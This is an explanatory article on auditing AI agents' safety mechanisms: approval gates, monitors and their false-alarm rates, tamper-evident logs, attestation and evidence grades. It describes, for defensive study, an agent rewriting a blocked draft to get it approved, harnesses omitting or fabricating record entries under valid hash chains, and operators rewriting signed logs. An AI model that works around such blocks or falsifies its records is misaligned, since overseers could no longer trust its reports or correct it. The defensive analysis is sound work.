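# Auditability and Measurable Detection Signatures for AI Safety Mechanisms

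## What it means to check a safety mechanism from its records

An AI system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to establish what it did and whether it complied with a rule. Outsiders often want to check its safety mechanisms, the parts of the system or its surroundings meant to prevent, stop or reveal harmful behaviour. For example, a sandbox confines a program to contain its mistakes, and a classifier sorts text or actions into permitted and forbidden. A monitor watches a running system and raises alarms, and an approval gate holds an action back until a person agrees to it. The firm that built such a mechanism can inspect it directly, but a customer, regulator or court mostly has to rely on the records it leaves.

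People asked for this kind of checking when AI systems could do much less than they can now. OpenAI's summary of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, lists questions that outsiders could not answer at the time, such as whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. The report's ten remedies include third-party auditing and audit trails. The problem has since spread from cars to office software because of AI agents, which are language models that a surrounding program allows to call tools. Agents can query databases, delete files, make payments and send messages. To judge an email that an agent has sent, a reader needs to know not only what the email says but also what the agent looked up, who allowed it to send the email, and what else it tried first.

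A failure mode is one specific way in which a system or a safety mechanism can go wrong. For example, "the gate lets an email through when the approval server fails to answer" is a failure mode, but "the gate does not work" is too vague to count. A detection signature is an observable pattern, with a stated rule and threshold, that indicates a particular failure mode. One example is one or more deliveries in the mail server's log with no matching approval in the hour before. The term "signature" comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts signature detection, in which defenders decide in advance which behaviour is undesirable, with anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual. Signature detection is quick and precise on known attacks but weak on new ones. Anomaly detection may catch new attacks, but an attacker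 can gradually train the detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

A log is a file in which software records events as they happen. A trace is the time-ordered log of one run of an agent, including its tool calls, results, approvals and messages. Instrumentation is the code and hardware that produce these records, so it limits what anyone can later check from them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models each step of a run as an action type, an input, an output, a timestamp and a context, such as the approval state or the chain of callers. A log entry preserves only some of those fields. If the instrumentation never recorded the recipient of an email, analysis of the log cannot recover it, though another system may have it.

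### Auditability, auditing, accountability and monitoring

People use "auditability", "auditing" and "accountability" as near-synonyms, which causes confusion. Nian and colleagues distinguish them. Auditability is a property of the system, which they divide into five dimensions, from recoverable actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, comparing it with a policy and assigning responsibility. Accountability is the goal, which they consider reached when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, who or what was responsible.

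*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets a stricter standard than Nian and colleagues do. It holds that an agent is accountable to a forum when the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with it, and impose a sanction. Kun's model is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the king, with armed force behind them if he gave no redress. If a firm keeps flawless records but ignores every finding, its agent is accountable under Nian and colleagues' definition but not under Kun's. Kun's definition seems closer to the ordinary meaning, but records can satisfy only Nian and colleagues', because sanctions have to come from a law, a contract or a market.

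Auditability also differs from understanding the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. An auditor who doesn't know why a model wrote an email can still establish that nobody approved it. Explanations do help, and some standards, such as "the agent must not discriminate", are hard to check without them.

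Monitoring is the practice of watching a system while it runs, usually so that its operator can react. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, separates monitoring from auditability in its companion report on agents, placing auditability under design and development and runtime assurance under operation and monitoring. Either can exist without the other. A monitor may flash a correct warning that an engineer dismisses and no file preserves, which leaves an auditor with no record of it to examine. A firm may also keep a complete log that nobody opens until a customer sues. Since a monitor is itself a safety mechanism, an auditor may want to check it too.

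### An office agent with an approval gate

In one example, a firm's office agent queries customer records and sends email for employees. The firm has installed a software gate that shows each draft to an employee and releases it only after that employee approves. The firm tells its customers that a person approves every external email. A recipient then reports that a message contained someone else's data. (The example combines a scenario from Nian and colleagues with one from Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.) An investigator now has four questions to answer, each needing different evidence.

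Whether the gate was in force depends on the configuration, which includes the version of the agent running that day, whether its settings included the approval step, and whether it had another route to the outside that bypassed the gate. In a worked case whose records Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, the agent's tool list includes an email tool with an approval step. An auditor can conclude from the list that the firm had set up approval and that nothing limited which domains the agent could email. The auditor can't conclude anything about what the agent sent in March, because a configuration doesn't record transmissions.

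The records of the run are the evidence for whether the gate acted on a particular email. In the worked case, the records for one email are clear. The authorization server, a separate program that issues permissions, logged an employee's approval at 10:02:11, along with the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logged a delivery with the same recipient and fingerprint. For another email, there is only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the authorization server holds no permission. That confirmation shows only that somebody, or something using that person's account, clicked a button. The firm's policy required a permission from the server, so the email broke the policy whatever the person intended.

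A trace can also mislead if it starts too late. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log keeps only the approved message, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent sent it normally or worked around a block.

Even if the gate was on and an employee approved the email, the record of that one email can't show whether the gate catches what it should. An employee who reads two hundred drafts before approving them leaves the same entries as one who clicks "approve" two hundred times without reading. Zhao and colleagues note that neither a confirmation nor a formal permission shows what the approver understood. To test the gate, someone has to slip in drafts known to contain another customer's data and count how many the reviewers stop. Each of these drafts is a planted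 fault, a failure introduced on purpose at a known place to test whether anyone detects it.

All of this assumes that the records are true. In the last part of the worked case, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The signatures authenticate the entries in the log but cannot reveal that one is missing. The mismatch does not prove that the agent was at fault, since a person may have used the shared account, but it could be noticed only because there was a second record from a different writer.

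The four answers vary independently. A gate can be on, act on every email, leave accurate records and still stop almost nothing. A supplier can quickly produce a screenshot of the settings page, but it is evidence only that approval was on, not that reviewers stop bad emails.

### Why most alarms can be false

Two rates are the main measures of how well a mechanism catches what it should. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A detector can score well on both and still raise enough false alarms to wear out its users.

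Suppose the firm adds an automatic monitor that reads all one million actions its agents take, 100 of which break the rules. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.94%. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are violations (the base rate), $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

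$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

When $p$ is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The firm would have to lower the false-positive rate to about one in 10,500 to make half the alarms real.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected operators to learn to ignore a detector that did much worse. He based this on studies of power stations and factories, because there were no experiments on computer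 security staff. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives a more severe example from medicine, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. A false-positive rate of one in 13,000 lowers the share of positives that are real from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% only reduces that share to 4.5%.

The firm's monitor is still useful to an auditor looking for violations after the fact, who can read 10,094 actions instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 violations. But if the same monitor controlled a gate that interrupted an employee at every alarm, the employee would soon learn to click through. The low number of violations among the unflagged actions, 5 in 989,906, doesn't by itself show that the monitor works well, because violations are so rare that a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of actions.

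Research papers usually summarize a detector's performance in a single number, such as ROC-AUC. Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate across all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ROC-AUC doesn't account for the base rate of failures or the threshold chosen in practice, so a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

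F1 does depend on the base rate. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are real, through their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. The monitor above would score about 0.97 on a test set of 100 violations and 100 harmless actions, but the same monitor scores about 0.02 on the million actions.

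An F1 score means little without a trivial baseline to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues provide one for CatchBench, a benchmark in which one task is to flag agents whose configuration grants more privilege than their work requires. Over 1,187 configurations, a set of rules based on published security guidance scores 0.654, while a rule that flags every configuration scores 0.601. Across the six data sources, the flag-everything rule ranges from 0.154 to 0.763 because the share of over-privileged agents varies. On one source, a rule that reads only the order of declarations scores a perfect 1.000, which reflects how the data was assembled rather than anything about privilege.

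### What a clean test can support

Suppose the firm plants faulty drafts and its reviewers stop every one. The miss rate in the test is zero, but the true rate could be higher. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same problem for surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It gives a formula, credited to Hanley and known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$, for $n$ above 30.

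If the true miss rate is $m$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-m) \approx -3$, and for small $m$ that means $m \approx 3/n$. So 300 clean tests support a miss rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, and most testing programs are too small to show that failures are this rare.

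Published results look weaker once sample size and base rates are taken into account. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a firewall that members of their group built to inspect an agent's tool calls before they run. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, blocking 48 out of 48 is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. If one call in ten thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the firewall's alarms would be real, even if it never missed an attack. Tests of this size cannot show more, so neither figure is a criticism of Aegis in particular.

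Even the 6% is generous, because the rule assumes independent tests drawn from the same population as the failures of concern. A curated set is not a random sample of what attackers will try, and 300 rewordings of one faulty email are much closer to one test than to 300. A count of zero is also only as reliable as the methods used to detect the event, a point that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes about medical trials. A year without a reported leak from the office agent may mean no leaks occurred, or that no recipient complained. Planted faults avoid this problem because the tester knows where each one is.

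### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions about the gate. Formal analysis derives what anyone could conclude from the records, given assumptions about who writes each one. It is most useful for showing that a conclusion cannot be drawn. For example, Zhao and colleagues prove, under an explicit model, that no sound rule can confirm from the agent's own log alone that a person approved every email. A proof cannot establish whether the firm's mail gateway behaves as the model assumes.

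Engineering design, including failure analysis done before a system runs, can give each failure mode an observable signal and show that recording it is practical. The Aegis firewall, for example, signs a record of every call and adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. An experiment is needed to test whether the signal appears when the failure occurs. Controlled experiments are also the main source of sensitivities and false-positive rates, because the experimenter knows whether each case is a real failure. Those rates apply to the faults, models and settings tested, and may not hold at another firm.

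Surveys can establish how many systems record approvals at all, though mostly for systems whose code or documentation is public. One good incident report proves that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and it may show which warning signs were present and who overlooked them. Incident reports do not show how often failures happen, because nobody reports the periods without incidents, and the author is often the organisation that had the incident. Laws and standards establish what an operator must record and who may ask to see it, but not whether the operator complied. Their requirements can also be incomplete. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

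## What a log can and cannot prove

An auditor who opens the office agent's log is looking for a verdict, such as "this email broke the approval policy, and the agent sent it for the sales team". Nian and colleagues write a verdict as five slots:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it happened, $\nu$ is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, $r$ is the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ is the record's protection against tampering. An auditor can fill in each element only if the log has a matching property. These five properties are the dimensions of auditability, and each has two measures.

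| Slot | Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: share of the needed fields that survive for those actions |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record reveals. Gap burden: amount of activity in the other phases |
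| Compliance | Policy checkability | Policy decidability rate: share of policies that the record can settle. Detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. Chain depth: average number of links recovered |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

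A run counts as auditable when seven of these measures meet thresholds specific to the deployment. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost have no threshold, because they describe how fast an audit is and how many resources it takes. The framework includes no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a customer learns little from the word "auditable" until the operator publishes them.

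### Scoring a small log

Suppose the office agent takes five actions during its run that the firm's policies cover, and the log misses some of what happened. The email is sent four minutes after the lookup.

| Step | What happened | Fields needed to reconstruct it | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up a customer | query, result, time, requesting employee | result |
| 2 | The agent submits a draft and a filter blocks it | recipient, attachment fingerprint, time, filter verdict | all four |
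| 3 | The agent submits a rewritten draft | recipient, attachment fingerprint, time, requesting employee | none |
| 4 | An employee approves the rewritten draft | recipient, attachment fingerprint, time, approver | none |
| 5 | The email tool sends it | recipient, attachment fingerprint, time, requesting employee | requesting employee |

Four of the five actions appear, so the action coverage rate is 0.8. Record fidelity averages the share of surviving fields over the four actions that appear:

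$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{4} + \frac{4}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.875$$

A log that recorded only "tool called" for every action would have perfect coverage but near-zero fidelity, so the framework has to measure both.

The run has five phases: lookup, first submission, retry, approval and sending. The first submission left no log entry. The retry left one, but nothing marks it as a retry. A phase counts as observed only if an auditor can infer both its existence and its label, so phase coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and the gap burden is two steps. If the filter had blocked forty drafts in a row, phase coverage would still be 0.6, because consecutive steps with the same label form one phase, but the gap burden would be 41 steps and action coverage would drop to 4/44, or about 0.09. Attribution completeness is also 0.6, since the log identifies the person behind only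 the lookup, the retry and the approval.

The decidability rate depends on which policies the firm has. Nian and colleagues restrict it to structural policies, which are rules a program can check mechanically.

| Policy | Fields it needs | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each external email before it leaves | approver, times of approval and sending | Yes |
| The email has the recipient and attachment that the employee approved | recipient and fingerprint, at approval and at sending | Yes |
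| The agent does not resubmit after the filter blocks a draft | filter verdict | No |
| No email leaves within ten minutes of a lookup that returned payment details | lookup result, times of lookup and sending | No |

If step 4 no longer recorded the approver's name but kept the recipient, attachment fingerprint and time, coverage would stay at 0.8 and fidelity would fall from 0.875 to 0.8125. But the decidability rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because nobody could tell whether an employee or an automatic rule approved the email. Every other policy about approvers, such as "nobody approves their own draft" or "only managers approve contracts", would also be impossible to check, however many more emails were logged in the same format.

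Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a policy $\pi$ is undecidable from the record if some field in $F_\pi$, the set of fields $\pi$ requires, is missing from every step that could bear on the policy. This follows because a verdict requires each field in $F_\pi$ to be recovered from at least one of those steps.

They concede that the result is not deep. It also assumes that any verdict on a policy needs all the policy's listed fields, but for real policies some of the fields are often enough. If the email had left an hour after the lookup, the log would show compliance with the payment-details rule whatever the lookup returned. If the approval had come at 10:05 for an email sent at 10:02, the log would show a violation even without the approver's name. The proposition is safest as a design rule that developers should list the policies first, derive the fields from them, and only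 then decide what to log.

An investigator can sometimes recover part of what a log lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can identify which agent wrote each passage. With all agent names removed from the output, the method correctly attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the text, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. This may help establish responsibility, but it won't recover an approver's name.

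### When the log is silent

The scores above use a list of what really happened, which an auditor usually doesn't have. With only the log, an auditor would see a run of four actions, all of them recorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measure of phase coverage, which doesn't distinguish a phase that didn't occur from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

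If the filter in the example writes an entry only when it blocks a draft, a missing entry may mean that the filter passed the draft, that it was off, or that its log failed. If it logs a verdict for every draft, a draft without a verdict is a warning sign. But a crash that stops the filter may also stop these markers, and an auditor would then need another record to know that there was a draft at all.

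A missing record does not prove a violation either. In the worked case by Zhao and colleagues, a storage migration erases one hour of the authorization server's log, and the agent's entry for an email sent in that hour names no permission. The permission may have existed, so they call the email undecidable and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This keeps the finding accurate, but it means an operator who loses the relevant hour of logs avoids a finding of violation. A contract or regulator could remove the incentive to lose logs by penalising the loss itself.

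### From an append-only file to an outside witness

The simplest protection for a log is an append-only store, a database or file that allows new entries but not edits. It stops ordinary users from changing existing entries, but anyone who administers the storage can turn off the append-only setting.

A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modern one. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

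$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service for agents, each log entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first gap in the numbering or mismatch between hashes. If someone alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches. If they also recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4, so they would have to recompute every later hash as well to hide the change.

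An intruder with enough access could recompute all the hashes, so designers use a keyed chain, in which computing a valid hash requires a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of such a chain with five kinds of tampering, including deleting a middle entry and splicing a forged hash into the entry that follows. The check caught all 500 attempts, but the simulated attacker never had the key. The check is also deterministic, so repeating each attack a hundred times adds little evidence. None of the five attacks cut entries off the end of the log.

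Unlike a shared secret, a digital signature uses two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking, so an auditor can verify entries without being able to forge them.

None of this stops the firm that runs the office agent from rewriting the log, because the firm holds the private key. To hide an unapproved email in entry 3, it can delete the entry, renumber the later ones, recompute every hash and sign the result. The new chain is valid, so it passes every check even though the email is missing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, reports this weakness in its own release, where one administrator controls both the log and the verifier. More generally, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an auditor must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems.

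An outside witness closes the gap without seeing any emails. Suppose that every hour the firm sends its latest hash and its number of entries to a party it does not control. An auditor later recomputes the chain up to that number and compares the result with the deposited hash. If the firm has rewritten that part of the log and rebuilt the chain, the hashes will differ, because the firm cannot construct another history that gives the deposited hash. The count matters because, as *BioFirewall* notes, a chain is still valid after its last entries are cut off.

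Log entries are protected only once they are deposited, so with hourly deposits the firm has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log has the same limit, since a signature added in June can't show whether the log was edited in May.

### Merkle trees and attestation

To check one entry in a plain chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and a trusted hash. With a Merkle tree, the check needs much less data. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, an inclusion proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the three in the right order and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.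 *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 KB.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. If a witness holds the root for entries 1–4, the firm supplies the hash that covers entries 5–8, and the witness checks that the two combine into the new root. If the firm has since altered entry 3, the two will not produce the new root.

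The firm could still keep two trees and show one to its customer and the other to a regulator. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, identified this risk, called a split view, but left part of the defence to later work. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses a defence from Syta and colleagues, in which a group of independent witnesses must all sign a root before anyone accepts it.

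All these methods protect entries after some program has written them. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware about which code and configuration produced a record, also covers the writing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe the auditor's steps. The hardware measures the loaded code, in effect by hashing it, and signs a report. The auditor compares that measurement with the published one for the expected code, then confirms that the key used to sign log entries belongs to the same protected area. If both checks pass, only that code could have signed the entries. The auditor then checks the signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs as before.

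An operator can no longer invent entries for code that never ran, but the code that did run may still be wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning of the fault. Attestation of the package alone would not have caught this. The auditor also has to trust the hardware's maker, and protected processors have leaked secrets through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing.

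### Two ways to grade integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity by the mechanism that protects it. Level 0 has none, level 1 is append-only, level 2 is hash-chained and level 3 is signed. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. They also grade the auditor's independence in payment and in model family.

| Tampering | Grade 0: the agent's own account | Grade 1: the provider's ordinary log | Grade 2: signed log with an outside witness | Grade 3: grade 2 plus attestation |
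|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its own record | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The operator or host rewrites the log | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The provider rewrites or forks the log after committing to it | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The provider fabricates entries before committing to them | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
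| Someone breaks the attestation hardware | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

The two scales rate the rebuilt chain differently. It has hashes and valid signatures, so it reaches level 3, the top of Nian and colleagues' scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure would give it only grade 1, because no outsider witnessed a root. Grade 1 is the more useful rating for a customer who suspects the firm. The mechanism scale is easier to apply, since anyone can read the level off a design document, whereas assigning an evidence grade requires knowing who holds the keys and whether the witness is really separate.

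An audit takes the evidence grade of the weakest record its conclusion relies on. If the approval server's log has a witnessed root but the mail gateway's log is an ordinary file, a finding that needs both gets grade 1, because an operator who wanted to hide an email would edit the gateway's file.

### Intact records that leave things out

A record can have the top evidence grade and still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues prove this with two imagined histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The logs, signatures, hashes and deposited checkpoints are identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only this evidence must give both the same verdict. Since "every email had permission" is true in one history and false in the other, the only sound verdict is "undecidable". The proof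 assumes that the agent's side can omit actions from the log, so it does not apply where every email must pass through a gateway that logs it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same point on working software. An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the program that calls tools for the model and writes down what happens. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

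Logs can also omit events when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. For this and one other reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. Such omissions are therefore not typical of harnesses in general, but an affected record contains no sign that anything is missing.

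Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records were faithful. Of the 14 records with a missing reply, the first model called 7 unfaithful and the second called 8. But the first also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, and the second rejected 11 of 14, so their judgments did not show which records were missing something.

A second log writer worked much better. The test sandbox kept its own ledger of the harness's calls to the model and actions on the environment, which no harness can avoid. Dai and colleagues compared each record with this ledger, counting events found only in the ledger as omissions and events found only in the record as fabrications. With the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. By the rule of three, zero out of 84 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, a firm with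 a thousand agent runs a day could face about 36 false alarms daily, so a deployment would need a larger test.

A log records only the events that reach it. A mail gateway, for example, records every email that passes through it but no message that an agent posts through a chat service. Many designs for tamper-evident agent logs do not try to solve this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only that nobody can alter the events that reach the recorder.

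### Declaring what a record covers

A record can also be incomplete because the reading behind it stopped early. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements from a company that observed 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times and stored a hash of what each returned. It excluded 82 addresses, or 2.4%, because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at its own limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a reading is correct, and the company could sign it, have it witnessed and attest it, but it would still be evidence about only the first 8 megabytes.

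The same happens if the office agent checks a long contract through a connector that cuts documents off at a page limit. The log can hold a genuine hash of the text the agent read, but an auditor who takes the hash as proof that the agent read the whole contract will be wrong.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a scope declaration to each important record. It has three fields: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the office agent's March emails, the declaration might read "all emails with attachments through the mail gateway, 1–31 March, excluding two hours of downtime on the 9th". If a record has no declaration, the auditor may use it only as evidence about the part observed. They keep scope separate from the evidence grade because a complete record may still be forged, and attestation doesn't guarantee that the observation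 finished.

Both the measurements and the idea of the declaration come from one company, Certisyn (2026). It has filed an intellectual-property disclosure for a draft standard on "coverage attestation", so it may profit if the idea spreads. Its measurements also cover web pages, not agent logs. The underlying point holds without them, because any reader with a size limit will sometimes reach that limit.

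A declaration is most useful for limits that the software can detect, such as a read cap. SWE-agent's records would probably have been declared "complete" even though they omitted a rejected reply, because the harness was not written to count such replies as part of the record. An auditor can test a declaration by comparing the log with another source's record of the stated population to see what is missing, which again requires a second writer.

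### Evidence that does not rely on the model's word

The model can be unreliable, as operators and harnesses can. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the events in a trace into hard and soft evidence. An event is hard evidence for a property if a deterministic program can accept or reject it by consulting an outside reference, without access to the agent's internal state. All other evidence is soft, because its value depends on the model having written something true. Hard evidence includes a rerun test suite and a legal citation checked against a register of cases. The model's message "all tests pass" and its written reasoning are soft evidence.

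If the office agent's own summary says "the customer approved this recipient", that is soft evidence. Hard evidence would be a lookup that finds the permission on the authorization server, with the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. Ng and colleagues want the harness to accept a task as finished only when the trace contains hard evidence for each requirement on a list fixed for that type of task. A model then couldn't get credit for work just by describing it convincingly.

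Hard evidence can still support a false conclusion. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable tests produce wrong decisions, but their definition of hard evidence requires a program to return "accept" or "reject" without requiring the answer to be right, so a program that accepts everything would qualify. They also cite a finding that 7.8% of plausible patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, failed the developers' full test suite. These patches had looked right because the original check ran only the tests that the human fix had changed. Those results were hard evidence that the patches passed the selected tests, but much weaker evidence that they fixed the bugs.

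Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a verifier "checks what it was written to check" and no more. They add that the person who wrote the verifier and the person who configured the agent may share a misunderstanding of the rule. If both think a partner company's address counts as internal, the agent will email the partner without approval and the verifier will pass the action.

The office example also shows a harder limit, because the customer cares that no email reveals another customer's data, and that depends on what the email means. A program can search drafts for names in the customer table, and a match is hard evidence that a name is there, but the search will miss a phrase like "the patient we discussed on Tuesday". Nian and colleagues leave semantic policies like this one as an open problem, so a firm that reports full policy decidability may have counted only the rules that were easy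 to mechanise.

What a log can prove also depends on the harness. Ng and colleagues argue that fake test results would break the evidence chain because no matching trace would exist. That holds if the model fabricates the results and the harness records accurately. In Dai and colleagues' test, however, the harness inserted a false sentence and the hash chain still verified. An intact log therefore doesn't show that a result is real, and the protection comes from rerunning the test or checking the outside server.

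### What fuller logs cost in privacy

Most of the remedies above require more fields, more copies and longer storage. A log detailed enough to show that the office agent leaked a customer's data may contain that data, where more people can read it. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher evidence grades mean keeping more records and making them more durable. Nian and colleagues note that this conflicts with data-minimisation rules, such as those in the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and do not claim to know which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

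Logging fingerprints instead of contents can reduce the exposure. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes keeping sensitive records private and publishing only cryptographic commitments to them. To check the policy that the sent attachment must match the approved one, an auditor only needs to compare their fingerprints. But a plain hash of an email address hides little, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, though the firm then has to keep the value and reveal it to the auditor.

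Encryption allows finer control. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. *aiAuthZ* also allows deletion. When contents pass their retention date, it clears the encrypted copy, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover digests of the contents and the decision made, not the encrypted copy. The firm can then prove that it approved an email with a certain digest at a certain time, but not what the email contained. If the recipient kept the email, an auditor can hash that copy and confirm that it matches. Otherwise, any policy that depends on the deleted contents becomes undecidable, just as if the firm had never logged them.

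Zhao and colleagues advise that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. Those fields are enough to support claims the firm knew it would have to defend. But investigators of an unexpected failure often need a field that no policy required, and a firm that has minimised its logs is less likely to have it.

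## Turning a failure mode into a detection signature

Before its agent runs, a firm has to decide which failures it wants to detect and what each would look like in the logs, because it cannot recover data that was never logged. Engineers in aerospace, car making and medical devices make similar decisions with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list how each part of a system could fail, why, with what effects, and what would prevent or limit the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version for AI that also links each failure mode to its observable signals.

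Many FMEA teams score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiply the scores for a risk priority number. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. If a team gives a bypass of the email gate 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, the risk priority number is 216. Adding a good detector might lower the detection score to 2 and the risk priority number to 48. But the scores are mostly opinions. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of attempts to automate the method, treats subjective scoring as a known weakness and reports that language models also score inconsistently.

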